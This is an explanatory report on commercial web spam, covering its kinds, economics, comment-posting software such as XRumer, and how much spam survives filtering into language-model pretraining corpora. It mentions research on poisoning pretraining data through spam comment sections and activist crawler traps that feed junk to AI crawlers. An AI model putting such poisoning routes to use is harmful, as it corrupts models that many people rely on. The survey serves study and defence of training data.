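# How commercial web spam shapes pretraining corpora and the behavior of language models

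## What web spam is and how web pages become training data

Web spam is material of little value to readers that people put on the web mainly to manipulate search rankings or collect advertising money. It may be a whole page, a link, or a comment on someone else's blog. Search engines have fought it since the 1990s. It now matters to AI developers too, because large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mostly from crawled web pages, and crawlers download spam along with everything else.

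In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found the same 61-word passage about wedding decoration 61,036 times in C4, a corpus that Google built to train its T5 language models. The passage offers "fantastic ideas, interesting arrangements" and trends "in the field of that make you more inspired", where a keyword seems to have dropped out of a template. It names no flower, venue or price. According to Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), Google made C4 by filtering a single snapshot of Common Crawl, a nonprofit's public archive of web pages. One step removed only exact repeats of paragraphs, so the wedding passage must have been in paragraphs that differed elsewhere.

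Lee and colleagues were looking for duplicates and did not sort them into spam and non-spam, but their lists include plenty of recognizable spam. C4 contained 984 pages from swarovskijewelryoutlet.org and 682 from nflfalconsjerseys.us, all near-copies of other pages. The team then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on C4 and had it write without a prompt. More than 1% of its output consisted of long passages copied word for word from the corpus, and most of those passages looked like advertisements. One, which occurs 5,497 times in C4, invites readers to call a toll-free number and talk to "our client service staff".

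### What counts as spam

A page is spam because of its purpose. *Web Spam Taxonomy* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) defines spamming as any deliberate action meant to win a page "unjustifiably favorable relevance or importance", given the page's true value. Google now defines spam as techniques that deceive users or manipulate its search systems into featuring content prominently. Until March 2025, its definition referred to "web content" designed for those ends instead of "techniques", as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Goes After Spam Practices vs Spam Content* (2025) reported. Defining spam by technique suits a search engine, which can track the links between sites and how a site behaves over time. People building a training corpus often have little more than the text, and a paragraph that is legitimate on one site can be spam on another.

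Search engine optimization (SEO), which means changing pages or links so that pages rank higher, is spam only when it is deceptive. *Adversarial Web Search* (Castillo and Davison, 2010), a survey of the field, quotes a 2001 test under which work is legitimate if a site owner would do it even without search engines, or if a search engine has given written permission for it. Writing a descriptive page title passes this test. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina use a stricter definition, which counts as spam every attempt to raise a page's ranking without improving its true value. They wrote that most professional optimizers spam by that standard.

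Ordinary advertisers pay openly for their placement. A company that pays a search engine for each click also has a reason to describe its page truthfully, since visitors who wanted something else cost money and buy nothing. Neither subject nor accuracy determines whether a page is spam, so pornography and misinformation are not necessarily spam. An adult site may attract its visitors honestly, and a false medical page may come from somebody who believes it. The text copied onto a spam page, meanwhile, may be entirely accurate.

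Bad writing is the hardest of these to distinguish from spam because the two often occur together, but Castillo and Davison treat spam and quality as separate axes. In 2006 Google temporarily removed bmw.de and ricoh.de from its index for deceptive redirects, although both sites held legitimate, high-quality content. A clumsy personal homepage, by contrast, is low-quality but not spam. A filter that scores quality will therefore miss some spam and remove some pages that are only badly written.

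Human judges also disagree about the boundary. Castillo and Davison cite two labeling efforts in which agreement between assessors reached 0.45 and 0.56 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Much commercial writing is near that boundary. An affiliate review, whose author earns a commission on each sale, may be based on weeks of testing or on the manufacturer's blurb, and so may a listicle of the ten best blenders. Product pages raise a different difficulty because they can be useful to people but repetitive as training data. C4 contains pages from the parking service SpotHero that differ in little more than the name of a restaurant, though a driver going to that restaurant may well find the page useful.

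The dispute also involves respectable publishers. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) announced a policy against "site reputation abuse", in which third-party content exploits the reputation of the site hosting it. Google later clarified how closely a host must be involved for the content to count as its own. Search Engine Land's *Google updates its spam policies document* quotes the added wording, which requires the host's staff, or freelancers working for them, to produce the content. Any estimate of the percentage of the web that is spam depends on how the people counting classified such cases.

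### The main kinds

The oldest kind, keyword stuffing, exploits how search engines match words. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina describe a simple scoring scheme in which a page's score for a word is the word's share of the page multiplied by its rarity in the collection. If "apple" makes up 6 of a page's 30 words and occurs in 4 of the collection's 40 pages, the score is 6/30 × 40/4 = 2. Adding six more "apples" raises it to 12/36 × 10, or about 3.3, without making the page more informative. Some spammers put entire dictionaries on a page so that it shows up in rare searches, which few other pages match. Others insert sales terms into stolen articles, producing sentences like "Remember not only airfare to say the right plane tickets thing".

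Copying takes less work than writing, but search engines penalize plain copies, so spammers "spin" text by swapping in synonyms. C4 contains two notices, apparently from a site that reviews other sites, apologizing for a delay. The site's staff are "unwavering" in one and "unshakable" in the other, and the reason given for the delay is high demand in one and "a heavy overflow" in the other. Phrase stitching, a related technique, joins sentences from several sources. In 2024, Google added a policy category for "scaled content abuse", the mass production of pages to win rankings.

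Doorway pages are pages with little content, made to rank for particular searches and send visitors elsewhere. A spammer might make one for every town where a client sells plumbing.

The next group of techniques uses links. A link farm is a set of sites that link to one another or to a client to make the target look popular. In a private blog network, one owner runs a group of seemingly unrelated blogs and sells links from them. These blogs often use expired domains, which are web addresses whose former owners let them lapse, because other sites continue to link to the old address for a while after someone new buys it. Comment spam puts the link on someone else's site. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's sample comment begins "Nice story" and then mentions a Las Vegas casino trip, in words that link to the casino's address.

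Some spammers instead break into sites with known security holes, which they can find through an ordinary web search, and add their own pages or links. The owner may not notice, because hackers often use cloaking, in which the server sends one page to a search engine's crawler and another to human visitors. Google warns site owners that hackers do this. A training corpus holds whatever the server sent to the crawler, so it may include text that no human visitor saw.

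### Why links are worth faking

A page's own words are poor evidence that anybody values it, since its author can write anything. PageRank, the method that helped make Google's name, uses links from other pages as evidence instead, and gives more weight to a link from an important page. Picture someone who clicks on links at random and, 15% of the time, gives up and jumps to any page at all. The PageRank of a page *p* is the share of time this person spends there:

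$$PR(p) = \frac{\varepsilon}{N} + (1-\varepsilon)\sum_{q \to p}\frac{PR(q)}{L(q)}$$

Here *N* is the number of pages, ε is the chance of a jump (0.15), the sum runs over every page *q* that links to *p*, and *L(q)* is the number of links on *q*.

In a web of three pages, a newspaper and a blog link to each other, a casino links to the newspaper, and nobody links to the casino. The formula gives the newspaper 0.49, the blog 0.46 and the casino 0.05, the lowest possible score. If the casino's owner then posts one free comment on the blog with a link to the casino, the blog divides its weight between two links. The casino's score more than quadruples to 0.21, while the newspaper's falls to 0.40 and the blog's to 0.39.

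A single link does far less on the real web, so spammers create links in bulk. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina advise a hypothetical spammer to link to the target page from every page the spammer controls and every outside page the spammer can write on. The target links back to the farm, and no page in the farm links outside it. Castillo and Davison add that arranging the links inside a farm cleverly gains nothing if no outside page links to it, which is why spammers use comment sections, hacked sites and expired domains. PageRank was probably only a small part of search ranking by the time they wrote, but links still affected it.

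Links also affect what becomes training data, though spammers probably never had this in mind. Common Crawl cannot download the whole web, so it ranks domains by harmonic centrality, a link-based score that is higher when many other domains can reach a domain in few clicks. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a study for the Mozilla Foundation, explains that the score helps determine which domains enter a crawl and how many of their pages it includes. Common Crawl's staff chose the score because they think it resists spam better than the alternatives, including PageRank and its variants. Because it is still based on links, enough fake ones could in principle raise it.

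### From page to model

A web page reaches a chatbot in seven steps. Developers vary the details and sometimes the order, but *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same sequence for the data-cleaning stages.

1. A crawler downloads pages. Common Crawl's monthly crawls held three to five billion addresses each when Baack studied them, and the archive offers both the raw HTML (the code behind a page) and a plain-text version.
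2. Text extraction strips out the code, along with menus and other boilerplate, and keeps the running text.
3. Filtering discards unwanted pages. Heuristic filters apply fixed rules, for example against too much repetition; language detectors keep the languages the developers want; and quality classifiers, small models that score a page by its likeness to chosen good text, reject the low scorers.
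4. Deduplication removes exact or near copies. Lee and colleagues did it both by cutting out repeated runs of 50 tokens and by dropping whole documents that shared most of their wording with another.
5. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, using a vocabulary that its builders derived from text statistics.
6. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token again and again across the corpus, and the training program adjusts its parameters to make the right token more likely.
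7. In instruction tuning, developers train the model further on examples of requests and good answers, so that it answers a question instead of merely continuing it.

The third and fourth steps matter a great deal because Common Crawl leaves most of the cleaning to its users. In 2011 the organization argued against removing spam, saying that people who build spam filters need spam to practice on. Its staff now try to keep spam out, partly because linked networks of junk pages can trap the crawler. The director told Baack of crawls filling up with "a bunch of junk pages trying to sell you blenders and stuff". AI developers do not train on the raw archive. Baack reviewed 47 text-generating models published between 2019 and October 2023, and at least 30 were trained on a filtered version of it. Such a version supplied over 80% of the tokens for GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI developed ChatGPT.

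A page in the archive may therefore never reach a model. Zhang and colleagues traced the output of tools that activists use to feed junk to AI crawlers. This junk is sabotage rather than commercial spam, but it takes the same path from the web to training data. Common Crawl had stored 564 distinct documents from three such sources. The researchers found one page from a crawler trap in FineWeb, a public pretraining corpus made from Common Crawl.

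Many assistants also use retrieval, which means they fetch web pages when a user asks a question and compose an answer from them. A spam page can affect retrieved answers within hours of being published, but it stops affecting them once it disappears from the search results. Pretraining uses crawls made months or years earlier, and what a model learned from a page stays in its parameters after the page is gone. Google's spam policies apply to retrieval. In May 2026 the company made explicit that they cover the AI-written answers in its search engine, as PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) reported. Demoting a page in Google's results does not affect the copy in Common Crawl.

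Three questions about the training route need evidence. How much spam remains in a corpus after filtering? How does the remaining spam affect what a model knows and how well its confidence matches its accuracy? Can the channels that spammers opened also carry text meant to alter a model's behavior? *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines the third question for comment sections, where anyone with automated posting software can place text on many pages they do not own, without knowing which of them a crawler will visit.

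## Studies of the spam trade and what it earns

Spam is profitable when the visitors it attracts are worth more than the pages and links that attracted them. Some visitors buy a counterfeit handbag or a prescription drug. Others click an advertisement, or follow an affiliate link to a shop. Some spammers hardly need visitors, because they sell links to other site owners. For a spammer who sells goods, the condition for making a profit is

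$$V \times c \times m > C$$

Here *V* is the number of visits, *c* is the conversion rate (the share of visits that end in a sale), *m* is the margin on each sale, and *C* is the cost of the pages and links.

A fake Chanel store received 93,509 visits in July and August 2014. *Search + Seizure* (Wang, Der and colleagues, 2014) estimated that the store took roughly one order for every 151 visits, which makes about 620 orders. The study does not give the store's prices, but its general example is a counterfeit handbag that sells for $250 and costs as little as $20 to make. At that margin the store would have earned about $142,000 in two months, before shipping, payment fees and promotion. The operators could have spent about $800 of that on each of the 174 doorway domains that brought in visitors and still broken even, whereas a new domain costs a few dollars.

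### Counterfeit goods and drugs

The researchers counted orders with a method that outsiders can use on many online shops. They began an order, noted its number, and began another a week or so later. Because the shops numbered orders in sequence, the difference between the two numbers showed how many orders had been opened in between. The shops assigned a number before charging a card, and some customers gave up before paying, so the count is an upper limit on paid orders. If half of them gave up, the Chanel store could still have spent about $400 per doorway. The visitor numbers came from the store's own traffic statistics, which its operators had left public.

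The same study also looked at the wider trade. Every day from November 2013 to July 2014, the researchers ran 100 Google searches for each of 16 brands or product types and checked the top 100 results. They recorded 2.7 million results, counting repeats, that led through 27,000 doorway domains to more than 7,400 counterfeit stores. Software trained on 491 hand-labeled pages grouped the pages by operator, using quirks in their code. It linked 58% of the results but only 11% of the stores to 52 campaigns, so the study describes the largest operators much better than the rest. Wadleigh, Drew and Moore ran different searches in the same year for *The E-Commerce Market for "Lemons"* and found that 32% of the results pointed to sites selling fakes.

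Better evidence of real sales came from a supplier whose website let anyone look up shipments. Its records showed 256,000 delivered orders in nine months. Customs and other authorities had seized about 19,000 more, and customers had returned only 1,319.

Legal proceedings to seize a domain cost 50 to 100 times as much as registering a new one, according to Wang, Der and colleagues. Brand owners had seized 3.9% of the stores in the study. By the time a brand owner seized the Chanel store's first address, the doorways were already sending visitors to a second. Google had put a "hacked" warning on only 2.5% of the results that led to counterfeiters.

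Drug sellers used similar methods. For *Measuring and Analyzing Search-Redirection Attacks in the Illicit Online Prescription Drug Trade*, Leontiadis, Moore and Christin (2011) ran 218 drug-related searches a day for about nine months. About a third of the results were hacked websites, many of them belonging to universities, that redirected visitors from search engines to an online pharmacy. Cloaking hid the redirect from anyone who typed in the address, which helps explain why the median infection lasted 46 days.

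The researchers could not see the pharmacies' orders, so they estimated conversion from the two ends of the chain. From search volumes and the share of infected results, they put the traffic through hacked sites at 20 million visits a month. At the other end, many of the pharmacies shared 21 payment sites, which together received 855,000 visits a month. About 75% of the domains linking to those payment sites were pharmacies, which gives

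$$\frac{0.75 \times 855{,}000}{20{,}000{,}000} \approx 3.2\%$$

If only one in ten visitors to a payment site completed the purchase, the rate would fall to about 0.3%, which would still mean about 64,000 sales a month. An earlier study attributed about 2,100 sales a month to Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent at least a fifth of all email spam at its peak.

The figures from Leontiadis and colleagues may not be lower bounds, as they call them, because they also found that about a quarter of the pharmacies were on a blacklist of email spammers. Customers who came from email would raise the number of payment visits without having used a search engine. The range from 0.3% to 3% is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate. It includes the Chanel store's 0.7%, which rests on much more direct evidence.

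### Pages that live on advertising

Many spam pages sell nothing themselves. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Fashion crimes* (2011), a blog post about a study by one of its researchers, describes sites known as "Made for AdSense", after the Google service that supplies many of their advertisements. The study, Moore, Leontiadis and Christin's *Fashion Crimes* (2011), examined how such sites exploit suddenly popular topics. The researchers estimated that the sites received about 4.3 million visits a month in total, by multiplying the number of searches for each topic by the chance of a user clicking a result in a given position (43% for the first result, 17% for the second).

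Each of these visits was worth very little. About 94% of them went to sites with pay-per-click advertisements, and the researchers assumed that 2% of visitors would click. The average price of a click, across all subjects studied, was $0.59. Multiplying the three figures gives about 1.1 cents a visit, or some $48,000 a month for all the sites together. This estimate excludes income from banners and commissions but includes the advertising platform's share. The researchers also expected the true click rate to be well above 2%, since the pages contained little except advertisements. Even several times 1.1 cents would be far below the $1.50 or so that a visit to the Chanel store was worth on the assumptions above. A site that earns its money from advertising therefore needs many visitors and pages that cost very little to make.

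These sites also appeared less often in results for popular topics. At least one appeared in the results for 60% of trending topics with fewer than 1,000 searches a day at their peak, compared with 17% of those with more than 100,000. The sites were also rarer on topics where advertisers paid more per click, although their owners would prefer those topics. Moore and colleagues suggest that competition from legitimate sites may be stronger there. If the pattern holds beyond trending topics, a training corpus will contain more advertising pages, relative to useful ones, on obscure subjects than on popular ones.

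### Inside one botnet

*Juice* (Wang, Savage and Voelker, 2013) gives the closest view of a spam operation. The researchers infiltrated a botnet (a network of hijacked machines under one operator's control) called GR, which consisted of hacked websites. They contacted about 40 site owners before one sent them the code the hacker had installed. From the code, the team learned how the sites fetched their instructions, which let them follow the network for nine months and download most of its earlier versions.

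GR was small, with about a thousand hacked sites at a time, but it could push a page up Google's rankings for a trending search within a day. When Google's crawler visited, a hacked site assembled a page from the text and images that search engines returned for the topic, and added links to other hacked sites. Over ten days in April 2011, GR accounted for 58% of the cloaked results the researchers found for trending searches. Most of its traffic went to sellers of fake antivirus software, which warns of invented infections and charges to remove them.

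In the summer of 2011 an FBI operation disrupted the fake-antivirus business, and GR's activity collapsed. Its operator tried malware, cut-price software and pay-per-click advertising, but never returned to the earlier volume. Cleaning up the hacked sites had much less effect. The researchers warned nearly 70 site owners, but only seven removed the code. They conclude that cutting off the income works better than attacking the pages. The timing supports this for GR, but studying one botnet cannot establish whether other spammers took over its share of the search results. The study contains no estimate of what GR earned.

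How much of a spam campaign ends up in a training corpus depends partly on how the spammer hides it. From the spring of 2011, GR's code served spam text only to visitors whose network address belonged to Google's crawler. A visitor that came directly from anywhere else, as Common Crawl's crawler would, received the site's original page. Many of the counterfeiters' doorways instead sent everybody the same keyword-stuffed page, with a script that covered it with the store once it loaded in a shopper's browser. A crawler that does not run scripts would save the keywords.

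### Selling links

Link sellers have a steadier business, because their customers pay in advance. For *Purchased Fame*, Van Goethem, Miramirkhani and colleagues (2019) bought 12 packages of links for $6 to $86 each. To have sites to promote, they registered 12 expired domains, restored old versions of the sites from the Internet Archive, and left them alone for at least four months. Most of the $6 packages consisted of links in fake user profiles on other people's websites. Every more expensive package used private blog networks, sometimes along with other kinds of links.

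The links did not reliably improve rankings. On Google, none of the sites given the most expensive packages visibly improved, and two dropped. On Bing, however, four of the 12 sites rose from outside the top 50 to first place for a search, including one that had received a $6 package. The researchers acknowledge that 12 purchases are too few to show how well bought links work in general. Still, a customer might keep paying because an occasional jump to first place is easy to remember.

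To find more networks, the team followed links from known network blogs to the customer sites they promoted, then looked for other sites that linked to those customers. A classifier identified 3,552 network blogs among 52,777 candidates. In a manual check of a tenth of its output, under 2% of the sites labeled as network blogs were mislabeled.

About 78% of the blogs' domains had previously belonged to someone else, compared with 48% of the other sites. Both figures are upper limits, because the researchers counted any change in the registration details as a change of owner. Search engines may treat a used domain as trustworthy from the first day because of its old links, whereas a new domain usually takes time to reach that status.

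Network blogs can also look legitimate. Each customer's link comes with an article on a related subject, which the seller either buys from a writer or produces with spinning software. The blogs' pages had a median length of 833 words, against 395 for the other sites, so a filter that drops short pages would remove a smaller share of the spam than of the other pages. The blogs' pages are probably longer because guides to search ranking recommend long articles.

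Van Goethem and colleagues could connect two networks to named sellers. They estimated each seller's monthly revenue by multiplying the number of new customers or links by the price of the seller's cheapest package.

| Seller | New customers or links in a month | Cheapest package | Estimated revenue | Estimated costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEO Ways | 796 customers | $150 | about $110,000 | about $6,000 |
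| Marketing1on1 | 3,520 links | $49 | $172,480 | $30,880 |

The revenue figures are estimates, because nobody outside the two companies saw any payments. The researchers describe them as lower bounds, since some customers must have bought larger packages, but the figure for Marketing1on1 could be too high. They counted each link as a separate sale, although every package included at least ten links and they may have seen several from the same purchase. The costs cover servers and domains but not writers or staff.

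For *Characterizing Key Stakeholders in an Online Black-Hat Marketplace*, Farooqi, Jourjon and colleagues collected every public listing on SEOClerks, a marketplace where people sell links, fake followers and similar services. Counting each buyer's rating as one sale at the listed price, they estimated total sales of about $1.35 million over roughly three and a half years. Links and other deceptive SEO made up about 44% of that. The best-selling link package cost $29 and had ratings from 1,364 buyers.

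A tenth of those who had sold anything on the site, 222 sellers, took 88% of the money. A group of 99 sellers, under 0.04% of the site's 278,760 users, took 56%. The first figure is a fairer measure of concentration because most users had never offered anything for sale, and the researchers selected the 99 partly because they were among the top earners.

By these estimates, Marketing1on1 would have needed eight months to take in as much as the entire marketplace did in over three years. Part of the gap must come from the method, since many buyers never leave a rating and the count misses paid extras. Large sellers also have their own websites and do not need a marketplace. Although SEOClerks is good evidence of what a link costs, it is a poor basis for estimating the whole trade's revenue.

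### Software that posts comments

Spammers can post comments without a network of blogs or a hacked server. The Register (2007) reported that a program called XRumer cost around $450 and, according to its creator, could post 1,100 comments in under 15 minutes. The price kept rising as the program improved, and a post in *XRumer discussion*, a thread on the XenForo forum, gave it as $650 from January 2013.

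Shin, Gupta and Myers (2011), in *The Nuts and Bolts of a Forum Spam Automator*, studied XRumer's documentation and ran its demo version against a forum of their own. The full program works in roughly this order:

1. A companion tool runs keyword searches on ordinary search engines to find forums and blogs on a suitable subject.
2. XRumer opens an account on each one, using email addresses that it can create itself, and clicks the activation link in the confirmation message.
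3. It tries to solve the CAPTCHA, the puzzle meant to keep software out. If it fails, it can pass the puzzle to a paid service, which in 2011 charged about $1 per thousand.
4. It looks for a discussion that matches the spammer's keywords, then for a general one such as "Off topic", and failing that picks the most visited.
5. It posts a message assembled from a template. The spammer might list "Hi!", "Hello!" and "What's up!" as greetings, and the program picks one each time. It can also choose the language from the site's address and add typing errors.
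6. It checks whether the message appeared and reports its success rate by type of forum.

Other XRumer features make the accounts look human. The program can ask a question from one account and answer it, with the link, from another. A newer function looked for real questions on a forum and posted relevant answers copied from elsewhere on the web, so that an account would have a history before it advertised anything. Some of the text these features leave on the page contains no advertisement.

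The program's users support several other businesses by buying CAPTCHA solutions and access to proxies, which are intermediate computers that hide where a message came from. Shin and colleagues also compared four rival programs, one of which sold automatic message writing as an extra. The researchers did not measure how many messages get through or what spammers earn from them, partly because testing this would have meant spamming real forums.

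At the speed its creator claims, a $450 program could post a million comments in nine or ten days. Spread over that many comments, the program costs 0.045 cents per comment, and solving a CAPTCHA for each one adds 0.1 cents. The total is about 0.15 cents per comment, excluding proxies and the spammer's time. At that rate, the $230 margin on one counterfeit handbag pays for almost 160,000 comments, so a spammer can profit even if moderators delete nearly all of them.

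Advertising income is too low for comment spam to be profitable through clicks alone. At 1.1 cents a visit, one in every seven or eight comments would have to bring in a visitor. But links in the comments can also improve a site's search ranking, which brings in visitors who never saw the comments. Posting on one more page costs almost nothing, so spammers have little reason to be selective. Their comments therefore end up on pages that few people read but that a crawler may still collect.

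### What language models changed

Spam text was cheap to produce long before language models. GR's sites assembled their text automatically from search results, and XRumer's templates could produce many variations on a greeting. But this text read badly, so a link seller who wanted an article that could pass for a real blog post had to pay a writer.

A language model removes most of that expense. An article of 833 words, the typical length on a network blog, is about 1,100 tokens. At $1 per million tokens, more than many small models cost, generating it costs about a tenth of a cent. Even at the low advertising income estimated for 2011, one visit would pay for the text of ten such pages. By May 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had identified 1,271 AI-written news sites with little or no human oversight, and by October it had identified more than 2,000. These counts are minimums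 because they include only sites that NewsGuard's analysts found and that presented themselves as news.

Cheaper writing lowers *C* in the profit condition but does not raise *V*. Thousands of new articles on an unknown domain earn nothing if no search engine shows them. So as text gets cheaper, more of the spammer's problem is getting a reputation, which can come from bought links, an expired domain, or an established site whose owner agrees to host the pages.

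### Google's rules and the European dispute

Google's March 2024 policy on scaled content abuse applies to mass-produced pages whether people or software wrote them. An earlier rule had focused on automatically generated text, which was becoming hard to tell from human writing. Using AI to write a page does not in itself violate the policy.

A second rule prohibits buying an expired domain mainly to exploit its old reputation with content of little value. Google gives the example of casino material on a former elementary school site. Buying an expired domain for a new and useful site is allowed, which makes the rule harder to enforce than a ban on all reused domains would be. Almost half of the ordinary sites in the link-network study may also have had an earlier owner.

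The third rule, on site reputation abuse, has caused the most trouble because it affects businesses that do not consider themselves spammers. A newspaper may let an outside company run a section of discount codes or product reviews on its site for a share of the income. Google sees this as renting out the newspaper's reputation, while many publishers see it as normal revenue that helps pay for journalism.

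In November 2025 the European Commission opened a formal investigation into whether Google's use of the rule breaks the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that requires the largest platforms to deal fairly with the businesses that depend on them. The Commission was concerned that Google was demoting news publishers' pages because they carried material from commercial partners, which would interfere with a legitimate way for publishers to earn money. Google called the investigation misguided and argued that without the rule, anyone could pay a trusted site to push poor content above better pages. It also pointed out that a German court had dismissed a similar complaint.

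The two sides disagree about whether outside material becomes part of the host's own business when the host consents to it and takes a share of the income. Whoever is right, people building a training corpus face the same problem, because a filter that selects pages by domain will accept the discount codes on a newspaper's site along with the reporting.

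## Counts of spam on the web and in training corpora

Spam's share of the web depends on whether one counts hosts (roughly, sites), pages or words. Consider a hypothetical web of 100 hosts. Spammers, who can publish in bulk for very little money, run 10 of the hosts and put 200 pages on each. The other 90 hosts have 50 pages each. Spam then makes up 10% of the hosts but 31% of the pages. If every spam page has 833 words and every other page has 395, the medians in the link-network study, spam accounts for 48% of the words. If a deduplication program then deletes three-quarters of the spam pages as near-copies and removes nothing else, spam's share of the words falls to 19%.

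Published counts use all of these units. Some use shares of search results instead, which also depend on what people search for.

### The raw web

The best-known count of web spam is in *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis* (2006). Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues inspected a random sample of 17,168 English pages by hand and judged 2,364 of them, or 13.8%, to be spam. The sample came from 105 million pages collected in August 2004 by the crawler of MSN Search, Microsoft's search engine at the time.

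With a sample that large, chance could shift the result by only about half a percentage point either way. The choice of crawl matters more, because MSN's crawler favored important, well-connected pages and screened out some spam. The researchers therefore consider their figure conservative.

Spam made up about 70% of the pages in the .biz domain and 35% of those in .us, while the .edu sample contained none. Restrictions on who can register a .edu address probably help, but they do not stop hackers, as the hacked university sites in the pharmacy study show.

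About 25% of French pages and 22% of German pages were spam, so the English figure would have been a poor estimate of the spam in a French or German training corpus.

Ntoulas and colleagues also found that spam was more common among longer pages. Spam must therefore have made up a larger share of the words than of the pages, although they did not calculate its share of the words. If spam pages were on average twice as long as the others, 13.8% of the pages would contain 24% of the words.

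Other published estimates for the raw web range from 6% to 22%. Some of that spread may come from differences in units and labeling. For example, one widely used research collection of British sites from 2006 labels whole hosts. It has 767 spam hosts and 7,474 others, so 9% of the labeled hosts are spam. Converting that to a share of pages would require knowing how many pages each host had.

Much higher figures come from ClueWeb09, a research crawl of about a billion pages from early 2009. Cormack, Smucker and Clarke belonged to two teams that had built separate search programs for the crawl, and *Efficient and Effective Spam Filtering and Re-ranking for Large Web Datasets* (2010) reports how much spam each team found. One team judged 756 pages from the top ten results for 67 test searches, and 612 of them (81%) were spam. The other team used different searches and judged 461 pages, of which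 295 (64%) were spam. In a subset of 50 million pages, the figures were 64% for the first team and 46% for the second.

These are shares of search results, so they are a poor measure of how much spam the whole collection contains. A simple search program will put keyword-stuffed pages in its top ten even if they are rare in the collection. The researchers also defined spam broadly. They included any junk page that was unlikely to be relevant to a search that might reasonably return it, and did not try to guess the author's intent. They spent roughly ten seconds on each page.

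To train a spam filter without reading any pages, they took the top ten results for 1,000 popular searches from 2008, beginning with "britney spears", and labeled all of them as spam. A filter could learn from these labels, which suggests that many of the results were spam.

Cormack and colleagues gave a spam score to each of the 500 million English pages in ClueWeb09. The scores only rank the pages against one another, so the percentage that counts as spam depends on where the user sets the cutoff.

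### Search results for product reviews

Commercial search engines have defenses against spam, but many users complain that their results have become worse. Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Is Google Getting Worse?* with 7,392 searches for product reviews, such as "best headphones" and "best anvils". They collected the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results. They ran the searches first in August 2022, then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023.

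For comparison, they ran the same searches on ChatNoir, a research search engine that ranks pages by a simple word-matching formula. It searched 200 million popular pages from ClueWeb22, a more recent research crawl. They also analyzed 79 million English pages from that collection without using search.

The researchers counted a page as using affiliate marketing if it had at least one link from any of nine large affiliate networks. Software identified reviews by typical phrases in their headings, and was right about 79% of the time in a manual check. The researchers also sorted the most frequent sites by hand into categories that included spam, meaning product lists with no real editorial content, and "review farms", which produce superficial reviews in large numbers.

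| Source of pages | Pages with affiliate links | Pages identified as reviews | Frequent sites classed as spam or review farms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, through Startpage | 29% | 54% | 11 of 45 |
| Bing | 42% | 59% | 23 of 62 |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 59% | 28 of 62 |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 39% | 4 of 30 |
| ClueWeb22 pages, without a search | 2.35% | 7% | – |

Bevendorff and colleagues write in their abstract that the majority of all search results use affiliate marketing, but their figures do not exceed 42% for any engine. In their introduction, they restrict the claim to high-ranking product reviews, and that version could be true. If every affiliate page among Google's results were a review, 29/54, or 54%, of the reviews would have affiliate links. The same calculation gives at most 71% for Bing and at most 34% for the ClueWeb22 pages, so most reviews in ClueWeb22 had no affiliate links.

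Affiliate pages made up 2.35% of pages on the web but 18% of the results when the research engine ChatNoir was used to search for product reviews. The commercial engines returned an even higher share. One likely reason for their higher share is that site owners optimize for Google and Bing and ignore research engines. But the commercial engines also search a larger and newer collection and are better at finding reviews, so optimization may not explain the whole difference.

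Affiliate links alone do not make a page spam, and the two researchers who classified the sites sometimes disagreed (kappa = 0.70). They resolved those cases in the site's favor. Some sites changed during the year, starting as apparently legitimate review sites and later filling up with product listings copied from Amazon.

Google's results improved somewhat over the year. The number of affiliate links on the most link-heavy pages fell after several of its ranking updates, but gradually rose again between them. Bing started much worse, but its number fell by almost 70% between February and August 2023. The pages' language became more repetitive on all the engines, however, so less affiliate spam did not necessarily mean better text.

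These results matter most for assistants that use retrieval. For pretraining, the 2.35% figure is more relevant than the 29% or 42%, because developers start from a crawl. However, that figure covers only popular pages, and a page can be spam without having an affiliate link.

### Training corpora after cleaning

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct figure for spam in a training corpus. The researchers applied heuristic filters and deduplication to 1.64 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text and kept 200 billion. They then sorted every page into one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, using a system they call WebOrganizer. The "Spam / Ads" format made up 2.2% of the tokens, or about 4.4 billion.

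The 2.2% is an estimate of the spam that remained after cleaning had removed 88% of the tokens. Many developers then apply quality classifiers, which reduce that spam further. The label covers pages that consist mainly of spam, keyword stuffing or short advertisements for something else, and pages with no apparent purpose.

The researchers wrote definitions of the formats, had a language model apply them to sample pages, and revised them where the results were ambiguous. They then used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to label 100,000 pages. For each page, the model received the text, the web address, the 24 definitions in random order and five worked examples. Labeling the whole corpus this way would have been extremely expensive, so the researchers trained a classifier with 140 million parameters to imitate the large model. They trained the classifier first on a million pages labeled by a smaller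 Llama model, then on 80,000 of the large model's labels.

The classifier chose the same format as the large model on 91.8% of test pages, and on 80.5% in its worst category. The test left out the 21% of pages for which the large model was less than 75% confident, and these probably include many borderline commercial pages.

Even small error rates matter for a label as rare as this one. If *t* is the true share of spam, *s* is the share of spam that the classifier recognizes, and *f* is the share of other text that it wrongly labels as spam, then the measured share is

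$$s\,t + f\,(1-t) = 0.022$$

If the classifier recognizes 80% of the spam and never mislabels other text as spam, the true share is about 2.8%. If it also mislabels 1% of the other text, the true share is 1.5%. The overall accuracy does not determine *s* or *f*, so either result is possible. Both estimates assume that the large model's labels are right.

The choice of categories probably matters more than these errors. Every page gets only one format, and several formats besides "Spam / Ads" include a good deal of commercial writing.

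| Format | Share of tokens | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Product Page | 11.5% | Descriptions and promotions of goods and services, including university courses |
| Content Listing | 7.9% | Product catalogs, site maps, search results, lists of news snippets |
| News (Org.) | 3.4% | Press releases and company blog posts |
| Listicle | 3.1% | "Top 10" lists and similar articles |
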